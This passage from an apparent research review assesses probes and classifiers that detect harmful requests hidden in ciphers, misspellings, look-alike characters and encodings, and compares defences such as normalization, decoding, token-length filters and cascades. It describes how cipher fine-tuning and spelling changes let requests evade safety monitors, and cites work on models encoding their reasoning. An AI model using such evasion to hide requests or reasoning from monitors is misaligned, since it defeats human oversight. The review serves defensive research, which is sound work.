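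The new probe still relies partly on keywords, as other harm probes do. He et al. wrote 448 harmless prompts that mention dangerous biological agents in contexts such as crossword clues and translations. Every probe did worse on these than on the main tests, and the new probe's AUROC was only 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points higher than SWiM's. Most of the probes also flagged harmless questions about a game in which players spread a disease.

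### Before and after the model learns the cipher

He and colleagues tested the probe on five ciphers that are rare in ordinary training data. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each cipher, using examples that explained it and encoded versions of everyday chatbot conversations. They then applied the original probe, without retraining it, to each copy. The table shows AUROC.

| Type of cipher | Original model | Model that has learned the cipher |
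|---|---|---|
| Characters become numbers | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Letters become grid coordinates | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Letters replace one another | 0.615 | 0.987 |
| Letters change order within words | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Neighbouring letters swap places | 0.642 | 0.989 |

On plain text, the AUROC was 0.999. Three other probe designs reached 0.965 to 0.989 on the same ciphers, so it was the change in the model that made detection possible, not Top-K pooling or the variance penalty.

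The probe's AUROC was only slightly lower on ciphered text than on plain text, but the difference may matter in practice. The probe scored the harmless exchange above the harmful one in about 1 of every 1,000 random pairs on plain text, and in 11 to 29 of every 1,000 on ciphered text. He and colleagues don't report the TPR at 1% FPR for ciphered text. In David and colleagues' experiment, typing errors lowered AUROC by less than the ciphers did here but caused many more misses at 1% FPR, so the drop in TPR with ciphers could be substantial.

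The cipher test may also have been fairly easy. He and colleagues had two sets of biology tests, one comparing harmful exchanges with ordinary chatbot conversations and the other comparing harmful and acceptable conversations about biology. The near-perfect score on plain text suggests that the cipher test used the first, easier set, where recognising the subject would help a great deal. On plain text, the probe's log-space AUROC was 96% on that set and 68% on the harder one.

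### The CIFR benchmark

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) studies a larger model and more varied ciphers. Its Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) concerns services that let customers fine-tune a model. A customer could teach the model a cipher, then send harmful requests in that cipher that an ordinary text filter can't read.

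Youstra et al. chose Llama-3.1-70B because smaller models reasoned poorly in ciphers. After fine-tuning on a substitution cipher, the 8-billion-parameter version answered only 24% of school science questions correctly in that cipher, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 83.4% in plain text. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 61% in the cipher and 94.8% in plain text. He et al. found a strong harm signal in an 8-billion-parameter model, so a model may recognise the subject of a ciphered request before it can reason well about it. But the two studies fine-tuned their models differently, and He et al. didn't measure how useful their models' answers were.

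CIFR includes models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, such as chat and protein research, and models fine-tuned to answer harmful requests in a cipher. Some ciphers replace letters with other letters, numbers or coordinates, and others hide a message in innocent-looking verse. The probe is linear and reads the activation at the last token of the input, at layer 32 of 80.

Youstra and colleagues trained the probe on activations from several fine-tuned models, covering four ciphers. They tested it on new prompts in those ciphers and in three others: another substitution cipher, another verse cipher and a coordinate cipher, whose family was absent from the training data. The table shows the range of accuracy across the tests in each group.

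| Detector | Models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes | Ciphers in the probe's training | Ciphers new to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 99.6–100% | 100% | 96.8–99.5% |
| Fine-tuned model, asked to judge the prompt | 86.0–99.9% | 87.4–99.9% | 88.5–99.7% |
| Separate Claude model, asked to judge the prompt | 83.0–99.7% | 45.8–100% | 80.7–100% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 65.9–99.8% | 0% | 0–0.2% |

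The moderation service missed nearly every ciphered request, as we would expect from a text classifier that can't decode them. The two language models had instructions to watch for encoded messages and did much better, although the separate Claude model missed more than half of the requests in one verse cipher.

The probe's lowest score was 96.8%, on the new substitution cipher, even though its training included two ciphers of the same kind. It scored 99.5% on the unfamiliar coordinate cipher. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught an average of 99.6% of the ciphered requests and flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts. At 0.2, it caught all of them but flagged 5.8% of harmless prompts.

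### Harm, or just the cipher?

In CIFR, every ciphered prompt is harmful, so a probe could succeed by flagging anything written in a cipher. The only harmless text that looks at all like a cipher is protein sequences, which biologists write as strings of letters.

A simplified example shows why the test can't rule this out. Suppose an activation contains just two numbers, h for harm and c for whether the text is in a cipher. For a ciphered harmful request, h is 0.3 because the model recovers only part of the meaning. Two possible probes each flag any score above zero.

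| Prompt | h | c | Harm probe: h − 0.15 | Mixed probe: h + c − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.5 |
| Harmful, plain | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Harmful, ciphered | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Harmless, ciphered | 0 | 1 | −0.15 | 0.5 |

Both probes classify the first three prompts correctly and disagree only on the last. CIFR has no prompts of that last kind. Its activations for ciphered prompts also come only from models trained on ciphers, so the probe could be detecting which kind of model produced them.

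Youstra and colleagues deliberately left harmless use of the cipher-trained models out of the benchmark. A cipher detector might be enough for a service that bans ciphers, but on a general service it would raise false alarms when people solve puzzles or paste in encoded data.

High accuracy on an unfamiliar cipher doesn't show that a probe detects harm, because a probe that detects only encoding can also generalise to new ciphers. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise when a model was writing encoded text, leaving each of nine kinds of encoding out of training in turn. Across eight models, the average AUROC on the omitted kind ranged from 0.975 to 1.000. The false alarm rate on harmless encoding tasks ranged from 0% with one Qwen model to 100% with Phi-3.5. The experiments tested text that models write, not ciphers they read, but they show that different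 encodings can leave a common signal in the activations.

Youstra and colleagues found that a probe trained only on plain text performed poorly on ciphers, and that adding a single cipher family to the training data improved it greatly. They conclude that the probe learned a representation of harm that doesn't depend on the cipher. But every example in the added family was harmful, so here too the probe may have learned to associate ciphers with harm.

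The size of the gain is also hard to judge. The graph of overall accuracy runs only from 93% to 100%, so the improvement was apparently no more than seven percentage points. But if most of the test prompts were harmless, a small gain in overall accuracy could hide a much larger gain on ciphers. For example, if a tenth of the prompts were ciphered, missing half of those would lower a probe's overall accuracy by only five points.

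### Did the other study include the control?

He and colleagues don't state whether they also ciphered the harmless exchanges. They write in their appendix that they applied the ciphers to the user's text, which could mean all users' messages or only the harmful ones.

Even so, their results are harder to explain as cipher detection. The probe's training data contained no ciphers, so the probe could not have learned to associate them with harm. Fine-tuning the model also raised AUROC from about 0.6 to at least 0.97 with the same texts and the same probe. If unusual characters alone had raised the score, the probe should have done better with the original model.

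If the harmless exchanges were in plain text, the probes may have detected the cipher rather than the harm. Fine-tuning could have given the models a strong internal signal for ciphered text that happened to raise the probe's score, but this seems unlikely because it would have had to happen in five separately fine-tuned models and with four probe designs. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports a similar AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on ciphered text for probes trained on plain text, apparently including a comparison of harmful and harmless biology questions.

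### What happens with stricter controls

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, studied Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two text classifiers that are themselves language models and so have activations of their own. The test set contained 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, each in 19 encodings. Most of the encodings were ciphers, while others used look-alike letters, invisible characters or a different word order.

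Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the plain versions of harmful and harmless requests and tested whether it could separate the two in each encoding. They then applied increasingly strict checks. The table shows how many of the 19 encodings passed.

| Check | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| The probe does better than chance | 17 | 12 |
| The length of the requests can't explain the result | 6 | 7 |
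| The probe does clearly better than on encodings the base model can't read | 4 | 4 |
| The probe still works on requests that were not in its training data | 3 | 4 |

The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, so scoring requests by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654. The difference in length might explain why He and colleagues' probes scored slightly above 0.5 before the models could read the ciphers. It can't explain why the probes scored higher after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning didn't change the length of the texts.

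The third check tested the base models from which the two classifiers were built. These models couldn't decode any requests in 12 and 14 of the encodings, respectively, so positive results for those encodings were probably false. For example, the probe's results suggested that Llama Guard had recognised 77% of the harmful requests in a simple letter-shift cipher while blocking none of them, but its base model couldn't decode that cipher at all.

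Finally, Zhang and colleagues checked for memorisation, because a probe that has seen the plain version of a request in training may recognise the same request in another encoding without detecting harm. When they tested the probe only on new requests, its best AUROC, for look-alike letters in Llama Guard, fell from 0.985 to 0.845. On new requests in plain text, the probe scored 0.935.

No cipher passed every check. The encodings that passed, such as look-alike letters, invisible characters and reversed word order, leave the letters or words largely intact. Zhang and colleagues describe the ciphers as unmeasured because the meaning may be present in a form or position that their linear probe couldn't use. Their classifiers had no special training on ciphers, so the result doesn't contradict He and colleagues' findings. Running the same checks on a model that has learned a cipher would be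 a much stronger test than CIFR.

### Why was plain-text training enough in only one study?

He et al. found that a probe trained without ciphers could detect harm in ciphered text, but Youstra et al. found that training on plain text alone was not enough. Three cipher types appear in both studies, so the choice of ciphers can't fully explain the difference.

The papers' different measures of success might explain why their results differ. He et al. report AUROC for ciphers, while Youstra et al. report accuracy, which also depends on the threshold. In the simplified example above, a probe trained only on plain text would naturally place its threshold halfway between harmless and harmful prompts, at h = 0.5. It would miss all ciphered harmful requests with h = 0.3, but the AUROC would still be 1 because those requests score above every harmless one.

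The probes also use different parts of the activations. The probe from He and colleagues combines all layers and many tokens, so it has more chances to pick up the meaning. Youstra and colleagues use one layer at the last token. If the model represents part of a ciphered message at earlier tokens, their probe depends on attention to carry that information to the last token.

The fine-tuning may also matter. He and colleagues taught their models ciphers with everyday conversations. In CIFR, the models also learned to give harmful answers, which could weaken any signal linked to refusal. A plain-text probe that relies on such a signal would then miss more ciphered requests, as the retokenization probe did when its model stopped refusing. Neither study tested these explanations. Training both kinds of probe on the same models and reporting both measures would show which explanations matter.

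### How many directions indicate harm?

Youstra and colleagues also tested whether the signal their probe used lies in a single direction. They trained a probe, removed the information it used, and trained a second probe on what was left of the activations. If the first probe used only the first number in a list of three, for example, the second would have to rely on the other two.

They repeated this 500 times. AUROC stayed close to 1 for about the first 100 directions and remained above chance until about the 300th. They conclude that the model represents harm in many directions, so a probe that uses only one of them could miss harm that appears in another.

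The figure of 300 directions is difficult to interpret because the procedure was not repeated with harmless ciphered prompts. Ciphered and plain text differ in their characters, token lengths and word boundaries, and each difference could affect many directions. Some of the 300 may therefore distinguish ciphered text from plain text, or one fine-tuned model from another. The missing control would show how many of them concern harm.

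### Does the model translate the cipher internally?

A probe trained on plain text can work on a cipher only if the model represents the decoded message much as it represents ordinary text. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, found evidence that one model does this. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in a simple letter-shift cipher before answering in English.

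Fang and Marks asked the model questions such as which city is the capital of the state where a famous person was born. They used the logit lens, which finds the vocabulary entries that an activation most strongly favours. In the later layers, the activations often favoured the English translation of the word the model was writing in the cipher. The effect was strongest around layer 58.

They also built simple probes for particular people and places from plain English text. For example, the activations resembled the "Sally Ride" probe most closely where the encoded reasoning mentioned her. This worked best around layer 20, so the best layer depended on the method. In both cases, the model's internal representation stayed close to English even though its visible reasoning was encoded.

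These were harmless concepts in text the model had written itself, so the experiment doesn't directly test a harm probe on ciphered requests. Fang and Marks also note that they trained the model only lightly, on translations of its original reasoning, which may have encouraged it to keep using English internally. A model that developed its own code might not use English internally.

Tests in other languages by He et al. fit the same explanation. The model had already learned those languages, and a version of the probe trained only on English had an AUROC of 0.9966 on them, compared with 0.9988 on English text.

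### When does the model decode the message?

Some models decode a cipher only by writing out the steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave GPT-4 seven-letter words in which each letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. For most shifts, the model decoded none of the words without written steps. When it wrote out the letters one at a time, its average accuracy rose to 32%.

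Prabhakar and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to work through the same steps but write an asterisk instead of each decoded letter. Accuracy was about as low as it had been without any steps. The model apparently had to write out the decoded letters before it could assemble the word. In a similar example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded a phrase correctly when it wrote out every letter but made a mistake when it encoded a phrase without doing so.

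If a model works this way, the activations at the end of a ciphered prompt may contain little of its meaning. A probe that reads only the prompt would then run before the model has decoded the request, even though the model could later understand and answer it. This is an inference, because Prabhakar and colleagues measured the model's answers, not its activations. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may decode more ciphers without writing anything down.

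Some research on plain text supports running a probe throughout the model's reasoning. In tests on seven reasoning models, *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) found that combining a harm probe's readings across the reasoning predicted later harm better than a reading from a single token. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that detectors that read only the prompt would miss a request whose harm becomes clear only through long reasoning, but it tested its own detector only on the prompt.

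*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole answer over several passes and have activations for the positions in that answer before they generate any words. A classifier using those activations caught many harmful requests that a prompt-only classifier missed, especially in one type of attack. None of these three studies reports results for ciphers.

The models in the cipher experiments may have decoded the requests earlier than GPT-4 would, because their fine-tuning taught them to work directly in the cipher. CIFR's probe reads the end of the input, so its success would be evidence of early decoding if we knew it was detecting harm. The streaming probe from He and colleagues could follow the decoding throughout, but they report only one AUROC per cipher, not the token at which the score began to rise.

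## Which defences restore detection, and what do they cost?

Some defences change the probe or the model, by reading activations after the end of the message, training the probe on typing errors or ciphers, or training the model to ignore token boundaries. A service can also leave both unchanged and repair the text before the model reads it, flag text that looks unusual, or add a second detector. Researchers have tested most of the text-based methods on text classifiers, so the gains may differ for probes.

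Repairing the text also has more drawbacks for a probe than for a text classifier. A service can give a text classifier a repaired copy of the message and let the model answer the original. A probe reads the model's own activations, so the model has to process the repaired text. The service can give the model only the repaired text, which changes what the user wrote, or run the model on both versions, which takes extra computation, but only for messages that the repair changes.

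### Normalizing the text

Unicode has separate codes for many variants of ordinary characters, such as the wide letters in "ｔａｂｌｅ", which East Asian typesetting uses. NFKC, one of Unicode's normalization forms, replaces these variants with the ordinary characters. The wide letters become "table", so the tokenizer can produce the usual token again. But the conversion can lose information. For example, it turns "10²" into "102", which would change a mathematics question if the model received only the converted text.

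Look-alike folding replaces all the characters in a group of look-alikes with a single one, so it can turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a". NFKC doesn't do this, because the Cyrillic character is a separate letter. A service for English or Polish can fold Cyrillic letters into Latin ones with little effect on normal text, but the same rule would damage ordinary Russian. For example, folding the Russian word стол ("table") would replace two of its letters with Latin ones, and the tokenizer would probably split the mixed-alphabet result into unusual pieces.

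A mixed-script check avoids this damage by flagging only words that combine alphabets. In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods across 40 language varieties. They measured how much of a watermark survived each clean-up. These watermarks are hidden marks that a program adds to a text by swapping in look-alike characters or inserting invisible ones. A character with eight possible forms can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits of hidden information. If a clean-up leaves only two distinguishable forms, 1 of the 3 bits survives, or 33%. Lower figures are better for a harm detector, because any variation that survives can still reach the tokenizer.

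| Language | After NFKC | After mixed-script check | After look-alike folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59% | 94% | 47% |
| Russian | 77% | 84% | 42% |
| Arabic | 47% | 97% | 13% |
| Hindi | 82% | 66% | 42% |
| Bengali | 87% | 53% | 30% |
| Thai | 90% | 64% | 18% |

The mixed-script check removed nearly half of the variation in Bengali but only 6% in English. Many Bengali look-alikes come from related scripts, which the check can flag as foreign. English letters have many wide and decorative variants that don't count as belonging to another alphabet. NFKC removes most of those variants, so it worked better for English than for Bengali. A service that tests its clean-up only in English could therefore misjudge how well it works in other languages. The percentages are also relative to different starting amounts, since English text can carry 4.78 bits per character through look-alikes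 and Thai only 0.76.

When Nemecek and colleagues combined compatibility conversion and look-alike folding with the removal of invisible characters and unusual spaces, watermark detection fell to about chance in every language. But some writing systems normally use invisible characters, which appeared in the ordinary text of 22 of the 40 language varieties. Khmer uses an invisible space to mark word breaks, and the Persian sample contained 1,739 invisible characters that control how letters join. A filter that flagged all invisible characters would flag ordinary Persian and Khmer, and one that deleted them would change the text.

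These results are for watermarks. *Baszta* measures the effect of normalization on a harm detector, a Polish text classifier with 124 million parameters. The normalizer replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, rejoins spaced-out letters, removes repeated letters and turns leetspeak (digits or symbols in place of letters) back into letters. It skips web addresses, email addresses and numbers because these rules could garble them.

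The developers altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways. The classifier makes five yes-or-no predictions for each prompt, one per category of harm. The table shows the share of predictions that differed from those on the unaltered text.

| Change | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Leetspeak | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces inside words | 10.0% | 2.4% |
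| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several changes together | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The program doesn't try to restore missing accents, because it is often unclear which letter was intended. In Polish, "sad" is an orchard and "sąd" is a court, so only the context can show whether a writer left out an accent. Combined changes were also much harder to undo than most single changes.

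The test favours the defence because the developers wrote the program to reverse changes they had applied themselves, and the classifier had seen look-alikes, leetspeak and missing accents in training. The test therefore doesn't show how well the program would handle substitutions its rules don't cover. It doesn't measure false alarms either, because all 520 prompts were harmful. False alarms could be a serious problem, since the classifier flagged 35.7% of the harmless texts in one Polish benchmark even without altered spelling.

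None of these rules corrects an ordinary misspelling such as "tavle". That requires predicting the intended word. The word-recognition network of Pruthi and colleagues did this, but it slightly reduced accuracy on clean text. If a name or technical term is missing from the corrector's vocabulary, the program may replace it with a more common word.

### Decoding before classification

Normalization works on individual characters, but an encoding such as Base64 changes nearly all of a text. If the detector can identify the encoding, it can decode the text and classify the result.

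*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) tests decoding as a defence for a small text classifier. A program searches each prompt for Base64, decodes it and adds a label to show that it was decoded. A compact language model then turns the prompt into a list of 384 numbers, which a conventional classifier uses to score how likely the prompt is to be harmful. Decoding raised the number of harmful Base64 prompts caught from 7 to all 100. The average score rose from 0.09 to 0.63, above the threshold of 0.25. Decoding took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

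The gain is large enough to be convincing despite the small sample, but it is unclear how often the defence would wrongly flag ordinary users' prompts. People also use Base64 for harmless things such as email attachments and images embedded in web pages, and the test included no harmless encoded prompts. The figures for plain text conflict. The classifier's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 124 of the 2,000 harmless test prompts, or 6%, but Ahmed and colleagues report that none of them scored above 0.03, which would mean it flagged none.

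The published rule for finding Base64 matches any four characters that Base64 can contain, so it would also match many ordinary words. For example, it would match the first four letters of "table", and decoding "tabl" produces three bytes that don't form valid text. A practical decoder would need to look for longer sequences and check that the result is readable before passing it on.

A program can decode a message only if it knows the encoding rule or can work it out. Base64 is a public standard, so its rule is known. For a cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places, a program could try all 25 shifts and keep any readable result. But a cipher that replaces each letter with another can use about 4 × 10²⁶ arrangements of the English alphabet, too many to try one by one. A program might still work out such a cipher from letter frequencies, although a short request may not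 contain enough evidence. A fine-tuned model may also have learned a private cipher that the service has never seen.

The monitored model could decode the text itself, since it may handle encodings that a separate program can't. Bin Safi found that prompting models to rewrite altered requests before responding usually made them refuse more often. A probe could then read the activations for the rewritten text, but generating that text takes time, and a rewriting mistake could remove the evidence of harm.

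### Flagging text with unusually short tokens

A service can also detect that text is probably encoded without knowing how to decode it. A cipher turns common words into strings that rarely occur in ordinary text, so the tokenizer has to build them from short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, use this to flag prompts by their average number of characters per token:

CPT = number of characters / number of tokens

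Their example is a harmless passage of 613 characters from a famous speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer divides it into 128 tokens, or 613 / 128 ≈ 4.8 characters per token (CPT). After a simple letter-shift cipher, the passage still has 613 characters but takes 294 tokens, so the CPT falls to about 2.1. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter flags the ciphered version and passes the original. The calculation adds almost no computation because the service has to tokenize the text anyway.

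Zychlinski and Kainan tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts, each in plain text and five altered forms: Base64, binary code, a letter-shift cipher, reversed text and leetspeak. Overall accuracy was between 99.7% and 99.9%, depending on the tokenizer.

The false-positive rate isn't reported, but it can be estimated from the results. For each tokenizer, accuracy was identical for four of the five alterations, which suggests that the errors in those four tests came from wrongly flagging the same plain prompts each time. If so, the filter flagged about 0.4% of plain prompts with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, 0.8% with either the GPT-4o or the Qwen 3 tokenizer, and 1.2% with the Gemma 3 tokenizer. The rates may be higher on new prompts, because the filter's thresholds were set using the same prompts it was tested on.

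Other languages are a bigger problem. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the filter can't reliably distinguish them from encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest first identifying such text with the older GPT-2 tokenizer, which splits a three-character Chinese greeting into six tokens. But then the method doesn't cover encoded Chinese or Arabic. Product codes, tables of numbers and protein sequences may also contain many short tokens, even in English text, and a service would need to test these separately.

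The filter also misses light changes. The speech excerpt normally has 128 tokens and would need at least 210 to fall below the threshold. A few typing errors would add far fewer than the 82 needed, so errors like those that weakened David and colleagues' last-token probe would rarely trigger the filter.

A short encoded passage inside a long ordinary prompt may not lower the average enough either. To find such passages, Zychlinski and Kainan propose calculating CPT separately for every group of five consecutive tokens. The speech excerpt would then have 124 overlapping groups, each of which could raise a false alarm. Zychlinski and Kainan give an example of this version but don't report its error rates.

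A low CPT shows only that the text is unusual, so refusing everything below the threshold would turn away harmless requests too.

### Training on altered text

A detector can also be trained on altered text. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*) trained a 600-million-parameter text classifier on Russian and English messages, including messages with eight kinds of alteration. They altered both harmful and harmless examples, so that strange spelling alone would not indicate harm. Where possible, they also paired each harmful example with a harmless one on a similar subject.

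One alteration imitates typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, a common accident that turns стол ("table") into "cnjk". An earlier version of the classifier missed 67.5% of harmful requests altered this way, and the released version missed 12.5%.

The earlier version of the classifier had trained on a slightly different conversion from the one in the test. Oblakov and colleagues made the two conversions match and also changed the balance of alterations in the training data. Because they made both changes between versions, the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The test also used a conversion the classifier had learned, so it doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar ones.

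The altered requests in the test were versions of 450 harmless and 345 harmful requests in Russian. The table shows the released classifier's errors.

| Requests | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| All eight alterations together | 13.9% | 12.3% |
| Wrong keyboard layout only | 26.2% | 12.5% |

Even after training on altered text, the classifier missed more harmful requests and raised more false alarms on it than on unaltered text. It flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout, an error that would affect people who forgot to switch keyboards as well as people trying to evade the classifier. Its miss rate was highest, at 30.7%, for harmful requests rewritten informally, a change that wasn't among the training alterations.

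Oblakov and colleagues tried six rounds of additional training data and a different training objective. Repeatedly, catching more of the altered harmful requests led to more false alarms on altered harmless ones, or the reverse. A larger classifier might balance the two errors better. On the same altered requests, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a text classifier with 8 billion parameters, flagged 5% of the harmless ones and missed 15% of the harmful ones, while HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 13% and missed 13%. But Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B took 153 milliseconds per request, compared with 14 for HiveTraceGuard-Pro.

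Probes also need altered harmless examples in their training data. Training the probes then takes more compute, because developers have to run the monitored model on every altered example to collect its activations.

### Adding a text classifier to a probe

A cascade can combine probes and text classifiers, in which a probe checks every request and a classifier that needs more compute checks only some. Kramár and colleagues tested this on requests for help with cyberattacks, using probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade allows requests with very low probe scores, treats those with very high scores as attacks, and sends the rest to a language model acting as a text classifier.

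They selected the probe that uses the highest ten-token average. Its errors differed from those of Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as the text classifier:

| Requests | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless requests | flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests | missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
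| Attacks using known jailbreaks | missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues combine results like these into one error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe's error rate was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A cascade had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Cascades worked best when they sent roughly 8% of requests to Flash. The margins of error overlap, so the differences in error rate are uncertain.

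Cunningham and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, found a similar saving when they tested cheap monitors for requests about biological weapons. Their cascade is simpler. The first detector passes requests that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a text classifier as large as the monitored model. If the first detector costs C₁, the second costs C₂, and a share f of harmless requests reaches the second, the average cost is

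C = C₁ + f × C₂

The costs here are illustrative because the real ones are confidential. If the probe costs 0.1% as much to run as the monitored model, and the large classifier costs the same as the monitored model, then sending 5% of harmless requests on to the classifier gives an average cost of 5.1% of the monitored model's. In the paper's tests, the best cascades cost less than a tenth as much as the large classifier alone, without a significant loss of performance.

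One of the best first detectors was a probe that keeps a running average of its token scores:

aₜ = 0.5 × sₜ + 0.5 × aₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the score at token t, and the average starts at zero. Token scores of 0, 1 and 1 produce averages of 0, 0.5 and 0.75, and the probe uses the highest average. A single altered token therefore affects the result less than it would if the probe used the highest individual score, though a misspelling can still lower several scores in a row.

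A retrained copy of the model's last layer, which uses activations the model has already computed, was also a good choice. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that costs 25% as much to run as the model, at an illustrative 4.25% of the model's running cost. It was more accurate than the probe but more expensive, so the probe was the better first detector when the whole system had to cost less than 5% as much as the large classifier.

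Cascades sometimes outperform the large classifier alone, and some in the Anthropic tests did so by a small margin. If the two detectors tend to make different mistakes, the first can pass a harmless request that the second would have flagged.

The results don't show how well cascades handle changes of spelling or encoding specifically. Anthropic's training data included ciphers, other languages and known jailbreak formats, and the test included both familiar and unfamiliar transformations, but the published results combine them. Anthropic also labelled attempts to teach the model a new cipher as prohibited in the training data. A detector that learns this could stop a conversation before any ciphered request arrives, but it might also interrupt someone teaching the model a cipher for a game.

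A cascade helps with altered text only if the second detector receives it. Suppose the probe allows every request scoring below 0.2 and sends those between 0.2 and 0.9 to the text classifier. A harmful request that scores 0.6 in plain spelling gets a second check. If a misspelling lowers its score to 0.15, the probe allows it, even if the text classifier would have flagged it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the stronger detector never receives a request that the weaker one confidently classifies as harmless.

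Most tests of these defences used alterations or attacks chosen in advance, so they don't cover attacks optimized against the detector. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their own methods don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

A service could catch some of the harmful requests the probe misses by sending any request with unusual spelling or encoding to the text classifier, whatever the probe's score. Either normalization or the characters-per-token test could identify these requests. If the test flagged 1.2% of harmless requests, as the estimate for Gemma 3's tokenizer suggests, checking them with a classifier that uses as much compute per request as the monitored model would add about 1.2% to the service's compute. Refusing them would avoid the extra compute but turn away 12 of every 1,000 harmless requests. None of these studies tested such a combination, and it would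 help only if the classifier could read the altered text or received a decoded copy.
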